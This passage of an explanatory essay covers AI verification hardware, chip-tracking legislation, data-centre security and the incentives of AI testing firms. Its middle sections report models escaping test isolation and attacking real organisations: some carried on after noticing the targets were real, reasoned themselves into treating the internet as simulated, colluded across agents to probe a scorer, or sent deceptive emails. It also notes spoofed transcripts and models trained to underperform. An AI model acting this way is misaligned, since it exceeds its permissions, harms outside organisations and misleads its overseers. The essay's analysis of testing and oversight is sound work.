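Researchers developed the flexHEG design with public money, and none of the people or institutions named here was selling chips. Dalrymple developed the original concept, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the first full version. At the time, Dalrymple and Ammann worked at ARIA, the British government research agency, and Aarne worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, hosts the 2024 report on his website, and ARIA commissioned the longer reports of 2025.

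In 2024 the team was assembling a proof of concept from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They wanted to give other researchers something to improve, and did not intend it to meet all of their own security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention another prototype in 2025, which uses precise measurements of a chip's power consumption. Neither device is close to one that a government could rely on.

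Participants in the Berkeley workshop on data-centre inspection favoured a different approach, which does not require either side to trust the other's chips. The owner of a data centre would declare what its machines were computing. Devices attached to the network would record samples of the traffic, and a separate, closed group of computers would check the samples against the declaration. The participants mostly agreed on what a minimum version should contain, but were still planning small demonstrations with standard parts.

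Companies have made more progress on individual components. IBM and a smaller firm, Private Machines, sell security devices with the highest American rating for physical protection. These devices are much smaller than AI servers, and adapting their casings to accelerators requires a way to let a lot of heat escape. TamperSec, the start-up that was seeking money to hire engineers, is trying to make such casings for AI hardware. Lucid Computing uses attestation for its proof of location.

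Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, wants kill switches, sensors that detect abnormal behaviour in AI clusters, and secure paths for running programs inside the chips, according to TechRadar. He argues that safety software assumes the hardware will respond to commands, including when someone tries to switch it off, and that a devious model might make this assumption false. He also wants monitoring to be a permanent feature of the hardware. Engineers now use it mainly to find faults.

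Ho was describing what future machines should have, not announcing a product. His proposal would help a developer control its own models, but a rival state would learn nothing from a switch that only OpenAI could inspect and operate. However, a guarantee processor also needs permanent monitoring and secure execution, so a developer that bought them for its own protection would be funding part of the flexHEG design. His speech also directly supports the builders' case, because a hardware engineer noticed that safety software depends on an assumption about hardware.

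### How chip location reached Congress

Location checks have moved furthest from proposal to product. Abbey Chaver, who reviewed AI security work at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and was giving a personal view, traces the idea from a report by the think tank IAPS, which defined the problem, to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then to a feature developed by Nvidia, which had the necessary chips.

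The most reliable way to locate a chip is to time a signal between it and servers in known places, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal travels faster. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip within two thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least thirty thousandths of a second. Real networks add delays, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. Attestation supplies the signature that shows which chip replied.

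American politicians want such checks because they suspect that companies are smuggling advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require chip makers to track their advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that banned users have obtained them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

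Nvidia's engineers may have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the interview. Foster has an interest in the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

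Nvidia's later conduct makes the account more believable. In December 2025 it had introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it announced that customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use the software so that the American government could audit where their chips were. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia praised this "new piece of technology" three days later, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate.

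Political pressure on Nvidia had grown sharply in the meantime. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American authorities were investigating over alleged smuggling. The board reinstated him eleven days later. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) shows that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act before he resigned, so the demand predated the scandal. But Foster said the scandal won the bill more support among his colleagues.

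On 3 December the sponsors won approval from the last senator they needed to include the act in the final defence bill. Earlier that day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) had quoted an advocate who gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. The senator's approval probably makes that estimate too low. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not passed this one as of 4 December.

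Huang's record counts against the idea that hard-technology founders would naturally give safety a higher priority. He co-founded the most valuable chip company in the world, which has more of the relevant engineers than any safety start-up will hire. Yet Nvidia let its trade association argue that tracking might be impossible, and made tracking compulsory for some customers only when Congress was close to acting. In its defence, Nvidia says that investigators have found only an insignificant number of smuggled chips, and a company can reasonably hesitate to monitor its customers before the law requires it. Still, Nvidia's engineering experience did not give it a reason to act sooner.

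Smaller companies had the opposite incentive. Three firms that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would profit from it, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik that relays an NBC report. If the report is accurate, it shows one way founders can help safety policy even when they don't set its goals. A company that sells the technology legislators want can tell them it exists, while the largest manufacturer's trade association is telling them it might not.

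The Chip Security Act would create a market for a limited product. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. The department could choose location signals or periodic inspections, though Rehman, who has no legal training, considers inspections too weak unless they come as a surprise. Because the requirement is limited to what is already feasible, the act would reward companies that can deliver now and give nobody a reason to develop a guarantee processor.

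According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the present bill would show where a chip is but could not switch off a smuggled one. Next year Foster plans to propose that advanced processors check for a valid licence before they connect. This licence is similar to the one in the flexHEG design, except that one government would issue it.

### Security that data centres don't buy

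Protecting model weights from thieves could create another market for the same hardware. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and advice from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Their owners increased spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Security features are cheaper to include at the start than to add later, so each year of construction without them raises the cost of fixing the problem.

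The experts' evidence suggests that three dangers are neglected: secrets leaking through a chip's physical emissions, tampering with equipment before it reaches the data centre, and the copying of model weights. Independent researchers struggle to study leaks through emissions because chip makers keep their designs secret. Weights should be easier to protect than ideas, since a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed and nobody can memorise it.

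IAPS expects companies to spend too little on all this because part of the harm would fall on national security and competitors. Companies may not report a theft either. OpenAI did not notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government.

IAPS mainly recommends creating a security standard for AI data centres, because none exists specifically for them. The standard would start with current good practice and raise its requirements in stages until they could stop an attack by a capable state. Governments could then make the standard a condition for buying or exporting equipment, and companies could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers. IAPS also recommends public research funding, sharing information about attacks, and moving the supply of important components out of China. It notes that foreign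 spies frequently break into even the most secure government systems, so a data centre that met the standard could still have its model weights stolen.

Petrie and colleagues hoped this commercial demand, together with export controls, would pay for early versions of flexHEG. Their example of an export control was the AI Diffusion Framework, an American rule of January 2025 that would have required strong security in some foreign data centres. In May 2025, a month after their report came out, the Commerce Department announced it was scrapping the rule. A founder who had designed a product to meet it would have quickly lost the expected customers.

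The market may also produce the wrong hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that commercial designers assume weaker attackers than a treaty would face, and that competition makes them release chips before they finish testing them. Most buyers cannot judge a chip's security, so chip security fails one of the four tests for leaving a problem to companies. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in designs from nonprofit open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which publish everything for others to inspect.

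If countries distrusted each other too much even for that, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every device would contain both. The device would work only while the two processors gave the same answers. No single company could supply such a device, however good its engineers were. Duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the system's price, which Aarne and Petrie think would be bearable.

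### Engineers, standards, customers or politics?

Those who have studied the problem report a shortage of people. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to five neglected areas of AI security, including the verification of computing, and their combined effort equals 40 to 60 full-time jobs. The field most needs security engineers who have worked at frontier developers, large cloud companies or national security agencies, people who know AI systems down to the hardware, and people who can write standards. The Berkeley participants were also looking for specialists in optical chips and in the hardware used for high-frequency trading.

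Chaver's review is less clear about founders. It lists entrepreneurs among the main shortages in one place, and among types of people who would merely be useful in another. It says that research groups which define security problems are the most mature part of the field, and that few organisations outside the frontier developers turn those groups' proposals into technology. This is good evidence for the builders' view that the field has more plans than products. But the organisations Chaver has in mind include nonprofits and engineering consultancies as well as start-ups.

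Petrie and Aarne's plan for a first working version of flexHEG gives a better idea of the skills needed. They divide the research into four projects that would cost between $10 million and $100 million in total.

| Project | Main skills | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data-centre operations | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Chip design and analysis | 12–44 |
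| Reliable record of each computation | Applied mathematics, firmware | About 24 |
| Automatic checking of rules | Computer science, mathematics | 14 or more |

These add up to between 52 and 92 person-years or more, not counting installation in data centres. The two hardware projects account for about a quarter of the low estimate and nearly three-fifths of the high one. So even the most physical proposal in AI safety needs a great deal of mathematics and software, and a team of only chip engineers could not finish it.

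IFP suggests spending about $30 million over three years, which is modest by the industry's standards. Goodfire raised five times as much in a single round. The money would fund a public or nonprofit programme to build a working prototype, agree open specifications with industry and then let companies take over. IFP argues that companies won't do this work on their own because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. One of the flexHEG researchers wrote the proposal, so its estimate isn't independent, but Nvidia's behaviour over location tracking supports the point about incentives.

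A lack of standards holds back both governments and founders. Aarne says that much of the technology exists in some form, but that governments can't require it or sign agreements about it until someone has defined it precisely. Without a standard, founders have to guess what future customers will need a device to prove. Researchers and officials can write standards. According to Chaver, a report on protecting model weights by the think tank RAND became a voluntary industry standard that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to in their safety policies. But researchers and officials need builders to tell them what a factory can make.

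A standard does not guarantee customers. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in normal conditions, 5% if regulators required it and perhaps 20% with strong political support. Chaver likes the idea of more start-ups because a company that wants revenue has to persuade people to adopt its product. But Chaver sees a large gap between what customers want now and what would protect against the most capable states. Start-ups are most useful where a partly secure product is already worth buying and improves the eventual solution. TamperSec's casings might be such a product.

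New companies also depend on established ones. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, the most promising part for an outside team to modify. Installing modified cards widely would still take substantial cooperation from chip designers or data-centre owners. A founder's most important relationship may therefore be with Nvidia or Amazon, and the most useful law may be one that gives those companies a reason to cooperate.

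The shortage that matters most depends on the product. Location checks mainly lacked political demand, since Nvidia seems to have had the engineers and the software before it had a reason to use them. Weight protection mainly lacks a standard and a way to make companies pay for the harm a theft would do to others. A complete flexHEG system needs all four, but a customer is the furthest away, because no government has agreed to a limit such a system could check.

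American export rules may not bring that customer closer. They serve one country's aim of keeping chips from another, whereas a treaty needs devices that both countries regard as neutral. Chinese officials might reasonably distrust hardware that began as a way to keep advanced chips out of China. The Berkeley participants found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for an AI treaty, and they disagreed about whether reliable equipment would change political leaders' decisions. Some thought it would answer the most common argument for racing, that the other side would never stop. Others thought governments currently want faster AI progress for its own sake.

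The argument for building verification hardware before there is a customer is that it takes years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantees to all the leading chip designs. It would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for training frontier models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the transition would end between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034. Seals, cameras and modified network cards could be ready sooner, perhaps within one to three years for the simplest enclosures. Governments that asked for verification only after a disaster would have to rely on these, unless a public agency or a donor had already paid engineers to build something better without knowing whether there would be a treaty.

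## What paid testing companies show about commercial incentives

Companies that test AI models already have some of the richest customers in the world, while makers of verification hardware are still waiting for customers. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer wants to know whether it could help someone hack a bank or a hospital. The developer can hire a specialist firm to find out instead of employing hundreds of extra security staff.

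Bad test results would embarrass the developer that pays for them. Supporters of safety companies can argue that selling tests still improves them, because sales pay for staff and equipment and bring access to unreleased models. Researchers can reply that a tester who upsets a customer may lose the contract, which compromises the tests. In 2026, a series of accidents at Irregular, an Israeli testing company, gave both sides some evidence. The accidents raise the questions of whether a tester is competent enough to run dangerous tests without hurting anyone and whether it is independent enough to publish findings that its customers dislike. An organisation can be competent without being independent, or the reverse.

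### Irregular's tests reach real companies

According to the Israeli business newspaper Globes, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company as Pattern Labs in 2023, after Lahav had researched AI at IBM and Nevo had worked in Google's research department. In September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. A year later it had about 50 employees. Its customers are the developers whose models it tests.

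In a typical test, according to a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express, Irregular tells a model to attack a target inside a simulated network, scores its performance and then recommends safeguards against misuse. Sequoia wrote that working inside the developers gave Irregular "unprecedented access", according to a later Bloomberg report.

In the tests that went wrong, the simulated network should have been isolated from the internet, and the models were told it was isolated. But someone had misconfigured it, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organisations' systems and attacked them, in most cases mistaking them for part of the exercise.

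The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. In six of them, a model had entered a real organisation's systems without permission. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents:

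- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter more of that company's systems. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then it convinced itself that the internet was simulated.
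- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to review the transcripts, and the search missed a batch that staff found in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit that tests models. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic then searched again and found nothing else as serious.

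Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular gives a similar figure in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says the trouble usually came hundreds of steps into a run, which makes it hard to spot. It can still be likely over many runs, and Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model is released. At Anthropic's rate, a tester that ran 5,000 simulations on each of ten models should expect about two to end in an attack on a stranger.

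At a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure. He said a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls set up wrongly, and that the fix was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. Anthropic accepts part of the blame. It says both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs as the tests ran.

Time pressure is the part of this explanation most closely tied to commerce, but the developer's schedule causes it, and changing the tester's legal form would not remove it. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing. A developer racing its competitors wants results quickly, and a tester that asks for two weeks may lose the work to one that doesn't. But a government laboratory that received a model three days before release would face the same deadline without selling anything.

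### Seven weeks of announcements

The public learned about the accidents in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in Irregular's tests |
| 4 August | OpenAI reports that its model attacked a real website in an Irregular test |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms a similar incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own report |
| September | Anthropic reports the fourth incident, from January |
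| 18 September | Google's confirmation that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May becomes public |

Irregular knew about the problem much earlier than this sequence suggests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm told the developers involved in late July. When a reporter asked on 7 August whether any other clients had experienced the problem, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's involvement did not become public for another six weeks.

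Irregular's own report makes the delay look worse. The firm wrote that, out of respect for its customers' processes, it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, dates the report to 14 August, five weeks before the news about Google. Either Irregular didn't count Google as a relevant customer or its statement was wrong.

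A tester can have good reason to delay disclosure, such as giving victims time to repair their systems. But Irregular says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July and had made sure that the affected organisations knew. It says it chose its timing for its customers' convenience. Irregular has not published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a confidentiality clause prevented it from speaking or it chose to wait.

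Security specialists also criticised the report's contents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that Irregular never gave the total number of incidents. Irregular argued that they all came from "a single evaluation scenario" and so were not really separate. Woodward replied that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Anthropic's account supports him and adds that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

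Woodward also noted that the report gives three explanations for why a fictional company shared a real one's name: an employee's oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the possibility that new websites appear after a test is designed. Irregular's promise to keep rechecking names would solve only the last problem. He said no outside reader could prove anything in the report false, because it gives no dates and doesn't name the people responsible for the repairs.

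Irregular claimed that existing tools were badly suited to monitoring its tests. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, objected that it should have solved that problem before selling the tests. Irregular has a partial defence, because ordinary security software raises an alarm when it detects an attack, and the logs of these tests are full of attacks that the models are supposed to make. But a company doesn't need new monitoring software to check, before a test begins, whether a machine can reach the internet.

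The Record complained that Irregular did not say whether anyone had notified the affected organisations. This seems unfair, at least to the version of the report on Irregular's website, which gives this information more than once. That version still doesn't say how many organisations were affected.

### Would a different institution have done better?

No contractor was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI says happened during an internal evaluation in what it calls a highly isolated environment. OpenAI's models got out of that environment and took test solutions from Hugging Face's systems. The attack was much larger than anything reported from Irregular's tests. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary of METR's findings in noze's *The METR investigation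 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

OpenAI's models got past isolation that was in place, whereas Irregular's network was open by mistake. Irregular's failure was more basic, but OpenAI's may be more worrying because better checklists would not necessarily prevent it. Neither case gives developers much reason to claim that they can test more safely on their own.

The UK AI Security Institute, which is government-funded, had an accident in the same month. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but it wanted them to attack only a simulated network. The institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI (2026) says its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, which included opening accounts with outside services. Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, planted malicious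 code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic's later review found the model very hard to turn away from the attack, even after it was told that real people were involved.

The government institute's figures and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. The institute found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in 0.004%, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower. But the institute counted any unsanctioned action, including harmless ones, while Anthropic counted only successful entry into a real organisation's systems. The institute also gave all its models internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers a large collection of tests in which Claude could have had access, and in many of them it may never have tried to use it. The institute says its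 investigation found no harm, so its count might be zero by Anthropic's stricter measure.

The time each tester took to notice its incidents is a better comparison. The institute began its tests on 25 July. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The incidents in Irregular's tests happened mainly in April and May, and were discovered in late July because a customer looked for them. On this evidence the institute monitored its tests more competently, although it had only 122 runs to watch and the data transfers may have been easy to see. The institute also made an avoidable mistake by not explaining to the models what they were allowed to do on the internet.

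The institute also published more quickly. Within about ten days of the discovery, it released a technical report that named the models, listed the incidents, gave the times of detection and promised an independent review.

METR can't be compared with the others on safe testing, because it investigated the Hugging Face breach and didn't run the test that caused it. Any ranking of the others would also favour organisations that don't search hard for incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If they publish their findings, the companies that searched most thoroughly will appear to have the worst records.

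These cases are weak evidence about competence, because a company, a developer and a government institute all lost control of models in tests within a few months of one another, with different models and rules. They are better evidence about independence, because each organisation chose how to report its bad news.

### Who can afford to publish bad news?

| Tester | Who pays | How it gets access to models | What it published about a failure |
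|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Owns them | Its own account, and let METR investigate |
| Irregular | Developers | By contract | A general account with no total |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Developers agree to share them | Models, number of incidents, times of detection |
| METR | Donors | Developers agree to share them | An investigation of OpenAI's failure |

METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing power. Donations provide most of its funding, including about $17 million arranged in 2024 by the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

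METR was not paid for the Hugging Face investigation either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Irregular's report includes no such assurance about what the company's customers asked it to leave out.

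The investigation also changed the explanation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had said that its models broke in to get the answers to a test, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. Hiding the answers more carefully to prevent a repeat would not stop an agent that was trying to study the scorer. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so an investigator who simply accepted the developer's records would have relied on false evidence.

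METR has also criticised a developer that gave it confidential material. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or makers. METR found the evidence generally clear but published objections to the reasoning in several places. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, METR tries to point out wherever its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, so readers can judge how much they have to take on trust.

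METR still depends on the developers for access. OpenAI let the investigators in for six days, but another company could offer two or refuse. Unlike air-accident investigators, who can examine a wreck without the airline's permission, METR cannot investigate without the company's consent. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by their models, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases or at least review the companies' own investigations.

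A government tester has no contract to protect, but it can still lose access to a company's models. In September the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given the UK institute its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The next day Anthropic announced an agreement with METR to investigate its own incidents. Whatever the reason for withholding the model, the risk of losing access might tempt an official to soften a report on one model in order to see the next.

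Organisations that need no permission to publish have the opposite difficulty, a lack of access to company records. Transluce, a research laboratory, announced in September that AI agents had made crude attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The behaviour resembled other activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently say that these agents were OpenAI's too. That was the most important fact, and OpenAI could check it in records that Transluce couldn't see.

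A developer can therefore put pressure on a tester by withholding money or access. Irregular is exposed to both kinds of pressure, while METR and the institute are exposed mainly to the loss of access. This gives the nonprofit and public testers an advantage, and their published work in 2026 is consistent with it. But the new donations that Manifund expects from Anthropic and OpenAI fortunes could weaken METR's advantage. If METR came to depend on donors who held shares in those companies, it would again rely on people who lose money when it finds something wrong.

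### Irregular's customers stayed

Mawby and Landes argued that companies discover their mistakes sooner than research groups because customers leave. But Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the firm had lost no clients over the events and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. More people were also applying for jobs there.

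Investors seem to agree with the customers. The next day, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital were leading a new investment round at $1.5 billion, more than three times the company's 2025 valuation. The round was not final. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so if the deal goes through, Thrive will have a stake in both a developer and the company that tests its models.

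There are better explanations for customers staying than that they don't mind careless testing. Developers shared the blame for the misunderstanding, and dropping a supplier that has just learned a hard lesson may be foolish. They also had few alternatives. Globes, citing CNBC, listed METR and Apollo Research as the other main organisations able to run such advanced cyber tests. The accidents also showed how capable the models had become, which increases the need for testing. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI's attack capabilities, said that companies such as Irregular were necessary but that testers needed better safeguards.

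None of these explanations supports the argument that the market corrects mistakes. The people harmed, whose systems the models entered, had never hired Irregular. Its customers suffered some bad publicity but still got their test results. The bank's monitoring software raised the same problem, except that here the supplier itself caused the harm to outsiders.

Selling tests has brought benefits that those who want researchers to lead should not dismiss. With its $80 million, Irregular could build elaborate simulated companies and hire people to run them. Its customers include four of the leading developers, and it says its work has influenced the testing of several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4. The market has room for more than one such business. Alice, another Israeli company, raised $140 million in August and had annual recurring revenue of nearly $100 million, according to Globes'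 *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026). Few grantmakers could support a testing industry of that size.

Alice tests models and also helps developers, including Anthropic and Google, simulate attacks during training so that their models learn to resist them. Nevo says that Irregular assists with training too. This is probably some of the most useful work either company does, but it makes it harder for them to judge models independently. A firm that helped to make a model safe would have to admit its own failure if it later found the model dangerous. Accountants faced a similar conflict when they sold consulting to companies they audited. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors of listed American companies from selling them many such services.

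### When the law requires an auditor

So far, developers have mostly bought tests because they wanted the results or the reputation for having been tested. New rules could require them to buy tests. In Illinois, SB 315 calls for outside audits of large frontier developers. A requirement like this gives founders a predictable market and investors a reason to fund them.

It also changes what developers want to buy. A developer has some reason to pay for a thorough test if it wants to know whether its model is dangerous, but if it needs a signature to satisfy the law, it may prefer the cheapest and quickest auditor the state accepts. Competition could then make audits worse, unless the law specifies what an audit must contain.

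California's SB 813 shows how strong that incentive might be. The bill, as introduced in 2025, closely resembled Ball's plan for private certifiers, so Stout's objection to certifiers paid by the firms they assess also applies to it. A certificate that helped a developer defend itself in court after an accident could be worth billions of dollars. The state could withdraw its approval from a lax certifier, but it would first have to find out that the certificates were bad.

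AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state, though enrolment alone would not show whether an auditor was any good. The bill would also give people a way to report misconduct by an auditor. That provision fits the Irregular case unusually well, since the organisations whose systems the models entered were not customers and had no contract under which to complain.

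The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the least legal force of these measures because it is voluntary, though it covers the most important companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A company could comply by hiring METR for a month of hostile testing or by paying a friendly firm to read its documents.

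Running independent tests and checking the developer's own tests might both count as external review, and the lighter kind is sometimes reasonable. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and measured the result. Repeating this would have been expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results instead. They could criticise how OpenAI ran its experiment, but they did not run their own. A law that requires only an "audit" lets the developer choose between these two kinds of review.

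### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they inspect comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment randomly divided 473 factories into two groups.

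Factories in one group kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages people's lungs. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Factories responded by cutting their average emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

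The auditors in both groups were private firms working for money, and their reports became more honest when the factory could no longer choose them and someone checked their work. This challenges researchers who think that selling safety work must corrupt it. It also challenges builders who expect customers' choices to keep a company honest, since the customers in Gujarat were choosing auditors who would lie for them. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show which helped most.

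A regulator could copy much of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on training, and the regulator would use the fund to hire an approved tester for each new model. The UK institute or a similar body could then repeat a random sample of the tests. A law could also guarantee testers access to the models, so that developers couldn't pressure them by withholding it either.

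The comparison is weakest on measurement. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and expect a similar reading, but AI tests are less settled, and two competent testers may honestly disagree about what a result means. A model trained to underperform on tests would mislead both the original tester and the checker. Random assignment also works better with dozens of auditors than with the handful of organisations that can run advanced cyber tests today. A fund that attracted new testing companies would help increase that number, which is a good reason for a regulator to want more founders.

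None of the Gujarat reforms would have isolated Irregular's network from the internet. An honest auditor with no conflict of interest can still leave a machine connected, and well-meaning people at Irregular and Anthropic failed to notice the connection for months. Rules for AI auditors would need to cover the auditors' own laboratories and require an inspection of their network isolation before any dangerous test begins. The rules could also set a minimum testing time for every company, such as two weeks, so that one that refuses a 72-hour deadline doesn't risk losing its customer to a faster rival.

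## Whether safety-minded companies keep their purpose

Critics of founder-led AI safety point to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders of all three warned early on that advanced AI could be dangerous, and their companies now compete to build it. Defenders reply that three companies are too few to show a pattern, and that most safety start-ups will never have the money to compete with them.

Outsiders find it hard to judge mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose. A company can have good reasons for changing its plans, and it will nearly always claim to have them. Outsiders therefore need to compare its explanation with what it first promised and what it later did.

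### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

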